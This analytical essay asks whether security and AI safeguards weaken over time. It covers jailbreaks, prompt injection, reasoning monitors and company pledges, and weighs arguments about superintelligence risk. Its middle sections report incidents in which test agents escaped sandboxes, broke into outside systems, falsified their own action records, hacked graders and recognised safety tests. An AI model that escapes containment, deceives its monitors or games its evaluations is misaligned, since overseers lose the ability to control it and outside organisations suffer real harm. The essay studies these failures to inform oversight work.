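NIST develops this approach in its guidance *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, revised in 2021. It asks engineers to assume that a capable attacker will get in and may go unnoticed for a long time. A resilient system should anticipate, withstand and recover from attacks, then adapt. NIST recommends, for instance, that engineers divide a network into sections so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest, set up decoys that no honest user would touch, and regularly rebuild machines from clean copies. Rebuilding a machine every night will remove an intruder within a day, though the intruder may return if the clean copy has the same flaw.

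Replacing keys limits the damage in a similar way. Suppose a hospital encrypts each month's records with a new key and keeps the keys in separate places. A thief who steals one key can read only that month's records. Modern web browsers agree on a new key with a website for each session and delete it afterwards, so someone who later steals the website's permanent key can't use it to read old sessions.

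Recovery needs at least one copy of the system that the attack hasn't reached. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the computers of Maersk, a Danish shipping company. Maersk had about 150 servers that each held a copy of the records of who could use its network. As Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* (2018), the malware wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Staff used that copy to rebuild the network. The copies protected Maersk against a broken server, but the malware could reach every copy that was connected. A company can guard against this by deliberately keeping a copy offline.

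Böhme's method for learning from each breach, which he calls vulnerability-guided hardening, has four steps.

1. Use some method to protect the system.
2. Look for an attack that succeeds anyway.
3. Repair the system, then find out why the method missed the flaw and improve it so that it catches the most general version of the problem.
4. Return to step 2.

The third step distinguishes this from ordinary patching. Under Böhme's method, for example, Google would have to repair its faulty cropping tool and also test the output of every editing tool for deleted material. He suggests treating security proofs the same way. Engineers would attack a system even after proving it secure, then use each successful attack to correct the proof's assumptions before proving it again. seL4's developers are doing something like this by adding timing to their model.

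Companies keep step 2 going by paying rewards, called bug bounties, to people who report flaws. Böhme describes a bounty as an economic guarantee. If a company offers $1 million for a way into its phone and nobody claims it, breaking in probably costs more than that. But this reasoning holds only if capable people are looking and nobody else pays more. Böhme reports that brokers were paying up to $3 million for a complete attack on a phone, and that one later offered $20 million. An unclaimed bounty may just mean that the finder sold the flaw elsewhere.

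The high prices are also a sign that the method has worked. In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, Böhme writes that the ability to read and change the memory at the core of a phone's operating system used to be enough to remove the maker's restrictions. After years of attacks and repairs, an attacker with that ability still has about a year of work left. He expects defences to approach a point where nobody can find another successful attack at a reasonable cost. That seems realistic only for a system that changes slowly.

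Vassilev recommends a similar cycle for chatbots, in which defenders search for harmful prompts that get through and update the filters to block them. In NIST's announcement, he describes an approach that combines red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf), continuous updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. This is good advice whether or not his theorem holds. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) also recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, and warns that repairs can introduce new risks.

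### What if the first breach is the last?

All these methods assume that the owner can survive a breach and try again. A bank can insure its cash and keep most of it elsewhere, so a thief who opens one vault doesn't ruin it. A company can replace a stolen password but not a stolen fingerprint. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, but it can't make people forget a medical record they have read, so the patient's loss of privacy is permanent.

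Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a breach each year, and its owner learns enough from each breach to halve that chance. The first breach comes after ten years on average, the second after another 20 and the third after another 40. An owner who can survive three breaches in 70 years will end up with a fairly safe system. But if the first breach would destroy the owner, the chance of getting through a century without a breach is about 1 in 38,000. Such an owner needs the chance of a breach to be very low from the start, because they won't be around to make repairs after one.

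People can learn from simulated attacks and near misses without suffering the full harm of a real disaster, though a red team finds only the attacks it thinks of trying. Airlines learned about volcanic ash from a near miss in which a 747's engines failed at 37,000 feet. The plane glided down out of the ash cloud, and the crew then restarted the engines and landed safely in Jakarta. If the engines hadn't restarted, everyone on board might have died, but other airlines could still have learned to avoid volcanic ash.

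## Have the safeguards on advanced AI failed over time?

AI companies are still learning what can defeat their safeguards, much as airlines in 1982 were still learning what could stop all four of a plane's engines at once. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm or being used to cause it. The companies rely on five main kinds.

| Safeguard | What it does | What can weaken it |
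|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Teaches the model to turn down harmful requests | People who keep searching for requests it will accept |
| Filters | Block harmful requests and answers with separate programs | The same search, and uses that the filters don't cover |
| Monitoring | Lets programs or people watch what a model does and the reasoning it writes down | Reasoning that is harder to read, and more activity than anyone can check |
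| Containment | Limits what a model can reach, for example by cutting it off from the internet | Stronger models that find unknown flaws, and mistakes in the set-up |
| Company commitments | Bind a company to hold back or stop in certain conditions | Competition, which gives the company a reason to relax them |

A long list of failures could mean that these safeguards weaken with age, or only that they are immature. If they weaken, their hazard rate (the rate at which safeguards that have lasted so far fail) rises over time, whereas if they are immature, it starts high and falls as people find and repair early mistakes. For example, the many early failures in NIST's quantum-resistant competition didn't mean that ciphers in general were getting worse.

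### Can experts still break every chatbot?

The best evidence on misuse comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal one works across many kinds of harmful request.

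Some models have become much harder to jailbreak. Xander Davies of the institute said in a talk that month that the time needed to find a jailbreak for these models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). UKTN (2025) reports this 42-fold increase as roughly 40-fold. However, protection varies by type of misuse, with jailbreaks taking about five hours to find for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

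Davies also found that differences in the models' capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in how well they resisted (R² = 0.097). So greater capability doesn't automatically make a model more resistant or harder to protect. He credits the improvement in resistance to engineering work.

The usefulness of a seven-hour delay depends on the attacker. It will deter most people who are merely curious, but a group that has spent months planning a biological attack can easily spend another working day on it. A jailbreak is also easier to share than a method of drilling a safe. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search took about 25 seconds per user. The company therefore has to detect a new jailbreak and repair the safeguard before many people can use it.

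A company can repair the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not those on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those copies stay the same while attackers learn. The safeguards on open-weight models fit Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's theorem better than any other AI safeguards do.

The institute's results show that skilled people could defeat the safeguards on every system it tested, but not how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use or whether the next generation will be better. Some of the testing has led directly to repairs. Anthropic says that work by the British institute and its American counterpart "materially improved the security of our systems". This is the company's own judgement, but it is consistent with the increase in the time needed to break the safeguards.

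Microsoft's red team was more pessimistic after testing more than 100 products, concluding in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". It also found that attackers don't need advanced mathematics to break an AI system, which suggests that many easy flaws remained in early 2025. Security work can still make a system safer every year even if it is never finished, as it did with the old code in OpenBSD.

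### Will anyone ever solve prompt injection?

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page or document, and an AI system that reads it on a user's behalf may follow them. In December 2025, a government agency and an AI company both said the problem might never go away.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with an older attack called SQL injection, in which somebody types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, such as a name. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and doesn't reliably keep them apart. The NCSC calls such systems "inherently confusable", and TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency therefore thinks a proper fix may never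 come.

OpenAI reached a similar view after releasing Atlas, a web browser in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. Within weeks, security researchers showed that they could manipulate the agent. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), but it was optimistic that it could keep reducing the risk. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained to find weaknesses so that the company could repair them before criminals used them. The aim is to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation" (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*).

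Both statements mean that some attacks will always be possible and that people should plan for them, but not that every user will eventually be a victim, just as many people never lose money to a scam. The word "ever" also goes further than the evidence, because the NCSC's reason is a property of today's language models, and somebody may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart.

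Until then, the NCSC advises developers to rely less on spotting malicious text and more on ordinary code that restricts what the system can do. An assistant that can read a customer's email but has no way to make payments can't empty the customer's bank account, even if a malicious email confuses the model.

New uses of AI can raise the risk even if a safeguard works as well as it did before. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains an attack and the defences stop 99% of attacks. One attack then succeeds for every million pages read. A chatbot that reads ten pages a day would be compromised about once in 270 years. An agent that reads 1,000 pages a day would be compromised about once in three years, and across a million such agents, about 1,000 attacks would succeed every day. A successful attack on an agent would probably also do more damage than one on a chatbot, because the agent can act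 on what it reads.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers

Containment is supposed to work even if a model misbehaves. AI companies rely on it when they test how well their models can hack, because they often switch off the filters to measure the models' full ability. The tests run in a sandbox, in this case an isolated virtual computer.

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to pass the test, and many had tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents looked for ways to cheat and thought that Hugging Face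 might have something useful, but the break-in didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, so the evidence wasn't fully reliable. METR warned that three people could not read all the material, and that it had left much of the analysis to AI agents that often make mistakes.

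Several layers of protection failed together. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software to many sandboxes, which made it a shared point of failure. The filters and other protections that OpenAI uses on its public products were off, as were the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which the company already used on many training runs.

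People also missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an OpenAI team saw some of them exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but according to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the software service. They repaired the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. On 20 July, a day after another alarm, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in.

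Under Schwartau's rule, a barrier must hold longer than it takes to detect an attack and respond. From 8 July, the agents took about three days to get into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI took 12 days to work out what they had done. The response was more than a week too slow, even without counting the warnings in May and June.

OpenAI then locked away the model that had driven the attack and paused some of its training for two weeks. It began moving risky work to stronger sandboxes. It also required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or tests. Fortune (2026) reports that monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from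 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted it more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its models can become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests after the event. The company had also improved its monitoring with hindsight, so monitors that can detect the July attack may still miss the next one.

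There was another breach two months later. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had announced a wider pause by 25 September. It took days to find and report this failure, whereas the activity that began in May had gone on for about two months.

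### The door that Anthropic left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models didn't need to escape from a sandbox, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the test computers connected to the internet. The models had been told that the computers were offline.

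Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that does 10,000 such runs has about a 35% chance of at least one break-in. The estimate is rough because four of the six runs came from the same faulty test.

Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July, and the earliest dated from April. In August it found a fourth, which its first search had missed and which had gone unnoticed since January. A much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, turned up nothing else as serious. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested "Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents". That seems fair, since Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI's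 announcement.

At first Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on faulty set-up. Its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic changed its mind and said that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a task. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

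Anthropic also no longer treats as reassuring its July finding that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. When researchers re-ran that model from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has since added a program that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before each test and to tell the model plainly what is off limits.

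The company tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken claims about a simulation. A monitor that relies on the model's own account is a poor second layer, since the same mistake can cause both to fail.

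Newer models did somewhat better in an imitation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

### Safeguards that nobody had to defeat

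Anthropic also left a gap in its protection against biological weapons. Since May 2025 it has used filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026.

This gap and the open internet connection are security failures, but they are weak evidence of how long a filter or a sandbox can withstand attack, because nobody had to break through one in either case. They are easy to fix once somebody notices them. They support the claim that organisations make mistakes, and a larger organisation with more systems has more opportunities to make them.

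Growth also caused trouble in Anthropic's training. Companies train models on many practice tasks, and if a model can pass a task by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them, though the checks themselves hadn't become worse. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, as people who monitor networks may do after seeing too many false alarms.

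These mistakes may also affect containment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and none of the ordinary Anthropic models tested misbehaved to the same degree. A flaw in training can therefore make a model more likely to try to escape its sandbox, so the two layers aren't independent.

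### Is AI reasoning becoming harder to monitor?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI relied heavily on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers or acts. In September 2026 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, whose safety documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow that reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

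A related measure is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reports that this rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra and calls the change an improvement. But it also makes the reasoning harder to monitor, because the model can more easily leave out what a monitor is meant to detect. Forkast also reports that Astra is the first model to reach the highest level of hacking ability on OpenAI's scale.

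OpenAI acknowledges that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but says it saw this mostly when it told the model to do so. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Better behaviour may not make up for worse monitoring. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times a month and the monitor catches 95% of cases, so it misses five. If a newer model misbehaves only 50 times but the monitor catches 80%, it misses ten, twice as many as before. These figures are invented, and the real number of missed cases at OpenAI could have risen or fallen.

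Astra's design may be part of the reason. It uses a technique that repeats some of the model's internal calculations before it writes anything, so the model can do more of its work without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried most about the precedent, since other companies may take the technique further until nobody can read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

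OpenAI knew that this monitoring might not last. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki and several colleagues had signed a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". The monitoring is the clearest case so far of an AI safeguard that has weakened over time. No attacker defeated it, and OpenAI could choose to build its next model differently.

### When a company relaxes its own rules

Rewriting a commitment is an even easier way for a company to weaken it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the policy came to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over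 a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses while its rivals continue, less careful companies may end up with the most advanced systems. But competition is also the most likely reason a company would want to skip a pause, so a pledge that lapses under competition fails when people need it most. Anthropic's policy now relies partly on a public roadmap instead, which the company describes as a set of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy.

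Both companies paused some work in 2026 without having made a binding promise to do so. Anthropic stopped its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents, and OpenAI stopped some of its own for two weeks. These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept delay after something has gone wrong. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong, which is the more important case.

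The new rules on alarms could weaken in the same way. If OpenAI's monitors raise several false alarms a day, each pause will delay work and cost money, and managers will be tempted to raise the threshold. NASA's rules gradually loosened like this before the Challenger accident, without anyone deciding to make the shuttle less safe.

### Decay or immaturity?

So far, the failures seem to have happened more because the safeguards were immature than because they weakened over time. Most of the failures in 2026 involved safeguards that were switched off, misconfigured or facing this kind of attack for the first time. Companies fixed many of them within weeks. Jailbreaks, which people have studied for longer, have become harder to find in the best-protected models.

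The number of incidents can't show whether safeguards have failed more over time, because nobody was searching for incidents systematically before July 2026. Anthropic's January incident came to light only because of OpenAI's. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. They would also need to record the number of runs. If a company had 10 incidents in a million runs one year and 20 in ten million the next, the count would double but the rate would fall by 80%.

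The two real signs of decay are the loss of readable reasoning in Astra and the loss of Anthropic's pledge. Containment may be a third, because a sandbox that is strong enough for one model can be too weak for the next, even if nobody has changed it. Thieves' drills improved in the same way, but safe-makers couldn't control when better drills arrived, whereas an AI company can decide not to run a stronger model until it has a stronger sandbox.

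Companies replace most AI safeguards within months, when they release a new model, so few will stay in use long enough to show whether they would eventually fail. A more useful question is whether each generation of safeguards works better than the last against the newer models it faces. Answering it would require the same team to repeat its tests with the same amount of time each time. The UK AI Security Institute has come closest to doing this for jailbreaks, but nobody has published a comparable series of tests for sandboxes.

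## What if one failure of an AI safety system could not be undone?

The companies whose safeguards failed in 2026 could repair them and carry on. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker worried that nobody could recover if the safeguards on a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, failed.

1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. Whatever keeps a superintelligence safe is a security system.
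3. If it fails, the result may be a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
4. Therefore, no such system is safe enough.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker support the third step by contrasting AI with cybersecurity. When a bank's security fails, somebody loses money and the bank can try again, but if the safety mechanism on a superintelligence fails, everyone may lose everything. Cybersecurity therefore aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to make sure none succeeds. They add that developers couldn't learn by testing, because "only one test run would ever be possible".

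The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because "eventually" could mean in a thousand years, and the third step is only that a failure *may* be final. The conclusion holds only if the failure happens while people still depend on the system and nobody can undo it.

The argument against building a superintelligence doesn't need the premise that every security mechanism eventually fails, which the record of locks, ciphers and software doesn't establish anyway. It depends on how likely an irreversible failure is, and over what period. Someone who thinks a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century already has an excellent reason not to build it.

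### The comparison with perpetual motion

In 2024 Yampolskiy compared AI safety to the search for a perpetual-motion machine. In a remark quoted in *Designing for perpetual control*, he said that an AI would keep learning and rewriting its code indefinitely, and that computer scientists claimed they could make a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that each new version is as safe as the last.

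The comparison is useful because small risks accumulate. If an AI rewrites itself 100 times a day and each rewrite has a 1 in 100,000 chance of introducing a fatal flaw, the AI will more likely than not have one within two years.

Perpetual motion would violate the laws of physics, but nobody has found a similar law against lasting safety. Undecidability theorems come closest, but they don't prevent a system from accepting only changes that someone can prove safe. A clock can run for centuries without perpetual motion if people keep winding and repairing it. People could maintain an AI's safeguards the same way if they understood the AI well enough to see what needed repair, though Yampolskiy doubts they would understand it that well.

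A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* pointed out that humanity is also a "perpetual learning machine", so nobody can guarantee that the next generation of people will be as safe as this one. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had made a similar comparison in 2016, writing that thousands of years of laws, education and religion had failed to make people safe, and that the best we can hope for is to reduce our dangerous tendencies to a level society can survive. Society has survived so far partly because no single person has been much stronger than everyone else together, but a superintelligence might be.

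### How Yampolskiy's advice changed

In 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker saw no conceivable way to enforce a ban on general AI, which can switch between very different tasks as a person can. They expected hardware to become so cheap that a small team in a garage might build it. They thought confinement and safety engineering would only delay the problems, and that narrow AI, designed for one kind of task, could provide most of the benefits.

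In a 2022 journal article, Yampolskiy conceded that some types of control may be possible in certain situations, but he thought partial control was probably insufficient in most cases. Progressive Charlestown's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024) reported his view that there is no proof that AI can be controlled. In 2026 he told an audience in Seoul, "We don't have to create general superintelligence" (Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026)).

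His technical view has therefore changed little, but his practical advice has become more hopeful in one respect. In 2016 he thought there wasn't much anyone could do to stop people from building general AI, and now he urges developers to choose not to build it. That choice looks more realistic than it did then, because the most advanced systems have come from a few rich companies rather than from individuals or small teams.

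### Would smaller failures come first?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker describe the failure of a superintelligence's safety system as binary: "either you have a safe and controlled superintelligence or you don't." Failures of today's AI systems vary much more. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the sandbox had failed completely, but nobody was hurt.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, treats that break-in as a warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a more capable group of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could probably recover from that.

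The amount of warning people get depends on the share of failures that are irreversible. If one failure in 20 is irreversible, developers have a 60% chance of seeing at least ten reversible failures first. If one in two is irreversible, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. The share presumably rises as AI systems become more capable, so the survivable failures of 2026 are weak evidence that a superintelligence's first failure would be survivable too.

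An AI that wanted to escape might also behave well until it was confident of succeeding, leaving no smaller failures to learn from. Even when there are warnings, they help only if people act on them. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June but let the tests continue.

### How long must the protection last?

Safeguards don't have to last forever if the dangerous period ends. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of safety research before AI systems reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the worst danger comes while AI is powerful but poorly understood, and safeguards mainly have to hold until researchers know how to build it safely.

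Replacing one model with another, like replacing a bank's locks, helps only if the risk keeps falling. That could happen if, for example, researchers learn to make AI systems whose goals reliably match people's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the risk of human extinction from AI, believes that such a method exists. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he writes that nothing in his argument is about "anything being impossible in principle". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He is pessimistic because we don't have the textbook and may not survive our first serious mistake. He asks only for a significant chance that anybody survives, not for perfection. Extreme worry about AI therefore doesn't depend on the claim that every security system fails.

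### Is an AI system an adversary?

The second step of the argument is to treat AI safety as a security problem, and security problems have an attacker. People who search for jailbreaks are clearly attackers, but it is less clear whether an AI itself is one.

Yudkowsky thinks AI developers need a security mindset, which means thinking about a system the way an attacker would. He says ordinary paranoia isn't enough. A website that scrambles its stored passwords limits the harm if a thief gets in. Similarly, a good AI design would stay safe even if its designers had guessed wrong about what the AI would try.

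The AI researcher Quintin Pope disagrees. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he argued that deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, is not like computer security. He added that a security mindset seems like a terrible way to raise children with good values. This is a reasonable point, because developers can influence what an AI tries to do by changing how they train it, whereas a bank can't choose what burglars want.

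Yudkowsky and Pope also disagreed about whether training would create an opponent. Yudkowsky worried that an AI trained to predict people's preferences would look for ways to make those preferences easier to predict. Pope replied, according to a summary of his post, that these systems make predictions without having prediction as a goal. Similarly, people have good eyesight but don't organise their lives around seeing well.

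A commenter on Pope's post defended the security mindset even for children, arguing that teachers need to choose examples carefully because a student may infer a wrong rule that fits the examples. The commenter also said that children respond to their upbringing because they already have ways of learning values from the people around them. An AI may not have these, so treating it like a child might not produce the same result.

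The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support. Nobody asked the agents to attack the company, and Amodei notes that they also tried to hack the "grader" that judged their work. That is close to what Yudkowsky feared, although these agents were trying to pass a test rather than to predict anything. But the agents could do this without being hostile to people, and different training might have prevented it. OpenAI's report that Astra breaks restrictions less often is consistent with training making a difference.

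In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely on theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Nobody could collect examples of human extinction, so it would be unfair to demand them. But a theory that predicts extinction should also predict smaller things that people can check, such as whether trained agents attack their graders.

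The risk from an AI depends on both its motives and its safeguards. If an AI tries to get past its safeguards ten times a year and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the risk is about 0.1% a year. Developers could reduce this to 0.02% by making each attempt one-fifth as likely to succeed, or by training the AI to try one-fifth as often. They would need a security mindset to check the result of that training, because the AI might have learned to hide its attempts instead of making fewer.

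### A risk budget

Suppose a country decides that it will accept at most a 1% chance of an irreversible AI disaster over the next 50 years. If the risk is the same every year, the most it can be, r, is given by

(1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.99

so r is about 0.0002. That is 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000.

All AI systems share this risk budget. If ten companies each run 20 systems that could cause such a disaster, and every system gets an equal share, each may have a yearly risk of no more than one in a million. If the number of systems doubles every year, each one's share will be about a thousand times smaller after ten years.

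Equal shares are a cautious rule, because adding up the risks overstates the total when systems tend to fail together. A million copies of one model are more like one system than a million, although they have more opportunities to fail. A shorter dangerous period would also allow a higher yearly limit, about 0.2% if the danger lasted five years.

The 1% ceiling is only an example, and it may not be strict enough. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

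Many experts think the risk is higher than the budget allows. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget a Föld színéről* (2026) reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 100 years at 99.9%. At a constant rate, that is about 6.7% a year, more than 300 times the budget. The same article cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI experts that put the chance of extinction at 5%. Spread over a century, that is about 0.05% a year, still more than twice the budget. These figures are opinions, and Katja Grace, who co-wrote the survey, said the disagreement is more about whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

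### Could anyone measure a risk that small?

As with locks, observation alone can't easily rule out small risks. It would take about 15,000 years of observation without a disaster to be 95% confident that a system's annual risk is below 1 in 5,000, and three million years to be equally confident that it is below 1 in a million.

A company with three million copies of a model could reach that total in one year. But the copies would all have the same flaws, and a year without incident would not be evidence that they weren't all waiting to attack.

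Engineers can instead divide a rare disaster into more common steps and measure how often each one happens. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance each year of seriously attempting to escape, its monitor misses 5% of such attempts, and its sandbox fails against 5%. Multiplying these gives 0.025% a year, slightly over the budget. But if one trick defeats both the monitor and the sandbox in 1% of attempts, it adds 0.1% a year, which is five times the budget. To be confident that such tricks work less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would have to see about 3,000 attempts fail without a single success, and those attempts would have to be as clever as the AI's own.

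The AI may also behave differently in tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a safety test. Good behaviour in the tests it recognised is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. If those included most of the tests that offered a real chance to do harm, good behaviour in the others wouldn't be much better evidence. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

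When a failure can't be undone, the acceptable risk of one is very small, and nobody can currently show that an advanced AI stays within that limit. Tests can still show that a system far exceeds it, which is a good reason to run them.

### Should developers build only narrow AI?

Narrow AI limits the damage when a safeguard fails, which is the best reason to prefer it. Yampolskiy's example of a useful narrow tool is AI that predicts how proteins fold. It may get a protein's shape wrong, but it can't empty a bank account or take over a data centre. According to Viet Nam News, he said in his Seoul talk that a general agent can fail in many more ways than a narrow system, and that developers may not be able to predict how.

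The main objection to building only narrow tools is that people want general systems. Yampolskiy said that much of today's development aims at a "drop-in employee" that can learn many tasks. A company that built only narrow tools could lose its customers to a competitor that built general ones. It is also hard to tell narrow projects from potentially general ones, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker called this an open problem in 2016.

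### Should they slow down?

In September 2026, Amodei proposed improving AI systems more slowly, without stopping. He thought this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Today's models are a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so extra time is more useful.

A delay helps much more, however, if researchers use it to make the AI safer. Suppose an AI will bring a constant 1% yearly risk of disaster from the day it arrives. If it arrives now, the chance of disaster over the next 50 years is about 39.5%. If it arrives a year later, that chance falls only to 38.9%. But if researchers use the extra year to halve the yearly risk, the chance falls to about 22%.

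In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small". He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He instead suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones.

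The main objection to the waiting period is that it may slow AI development far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated, with high uncertainty, that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably need an agreement.

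They have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but a joint slowdown is a much bigger step. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Leicht (2026) adds in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice.

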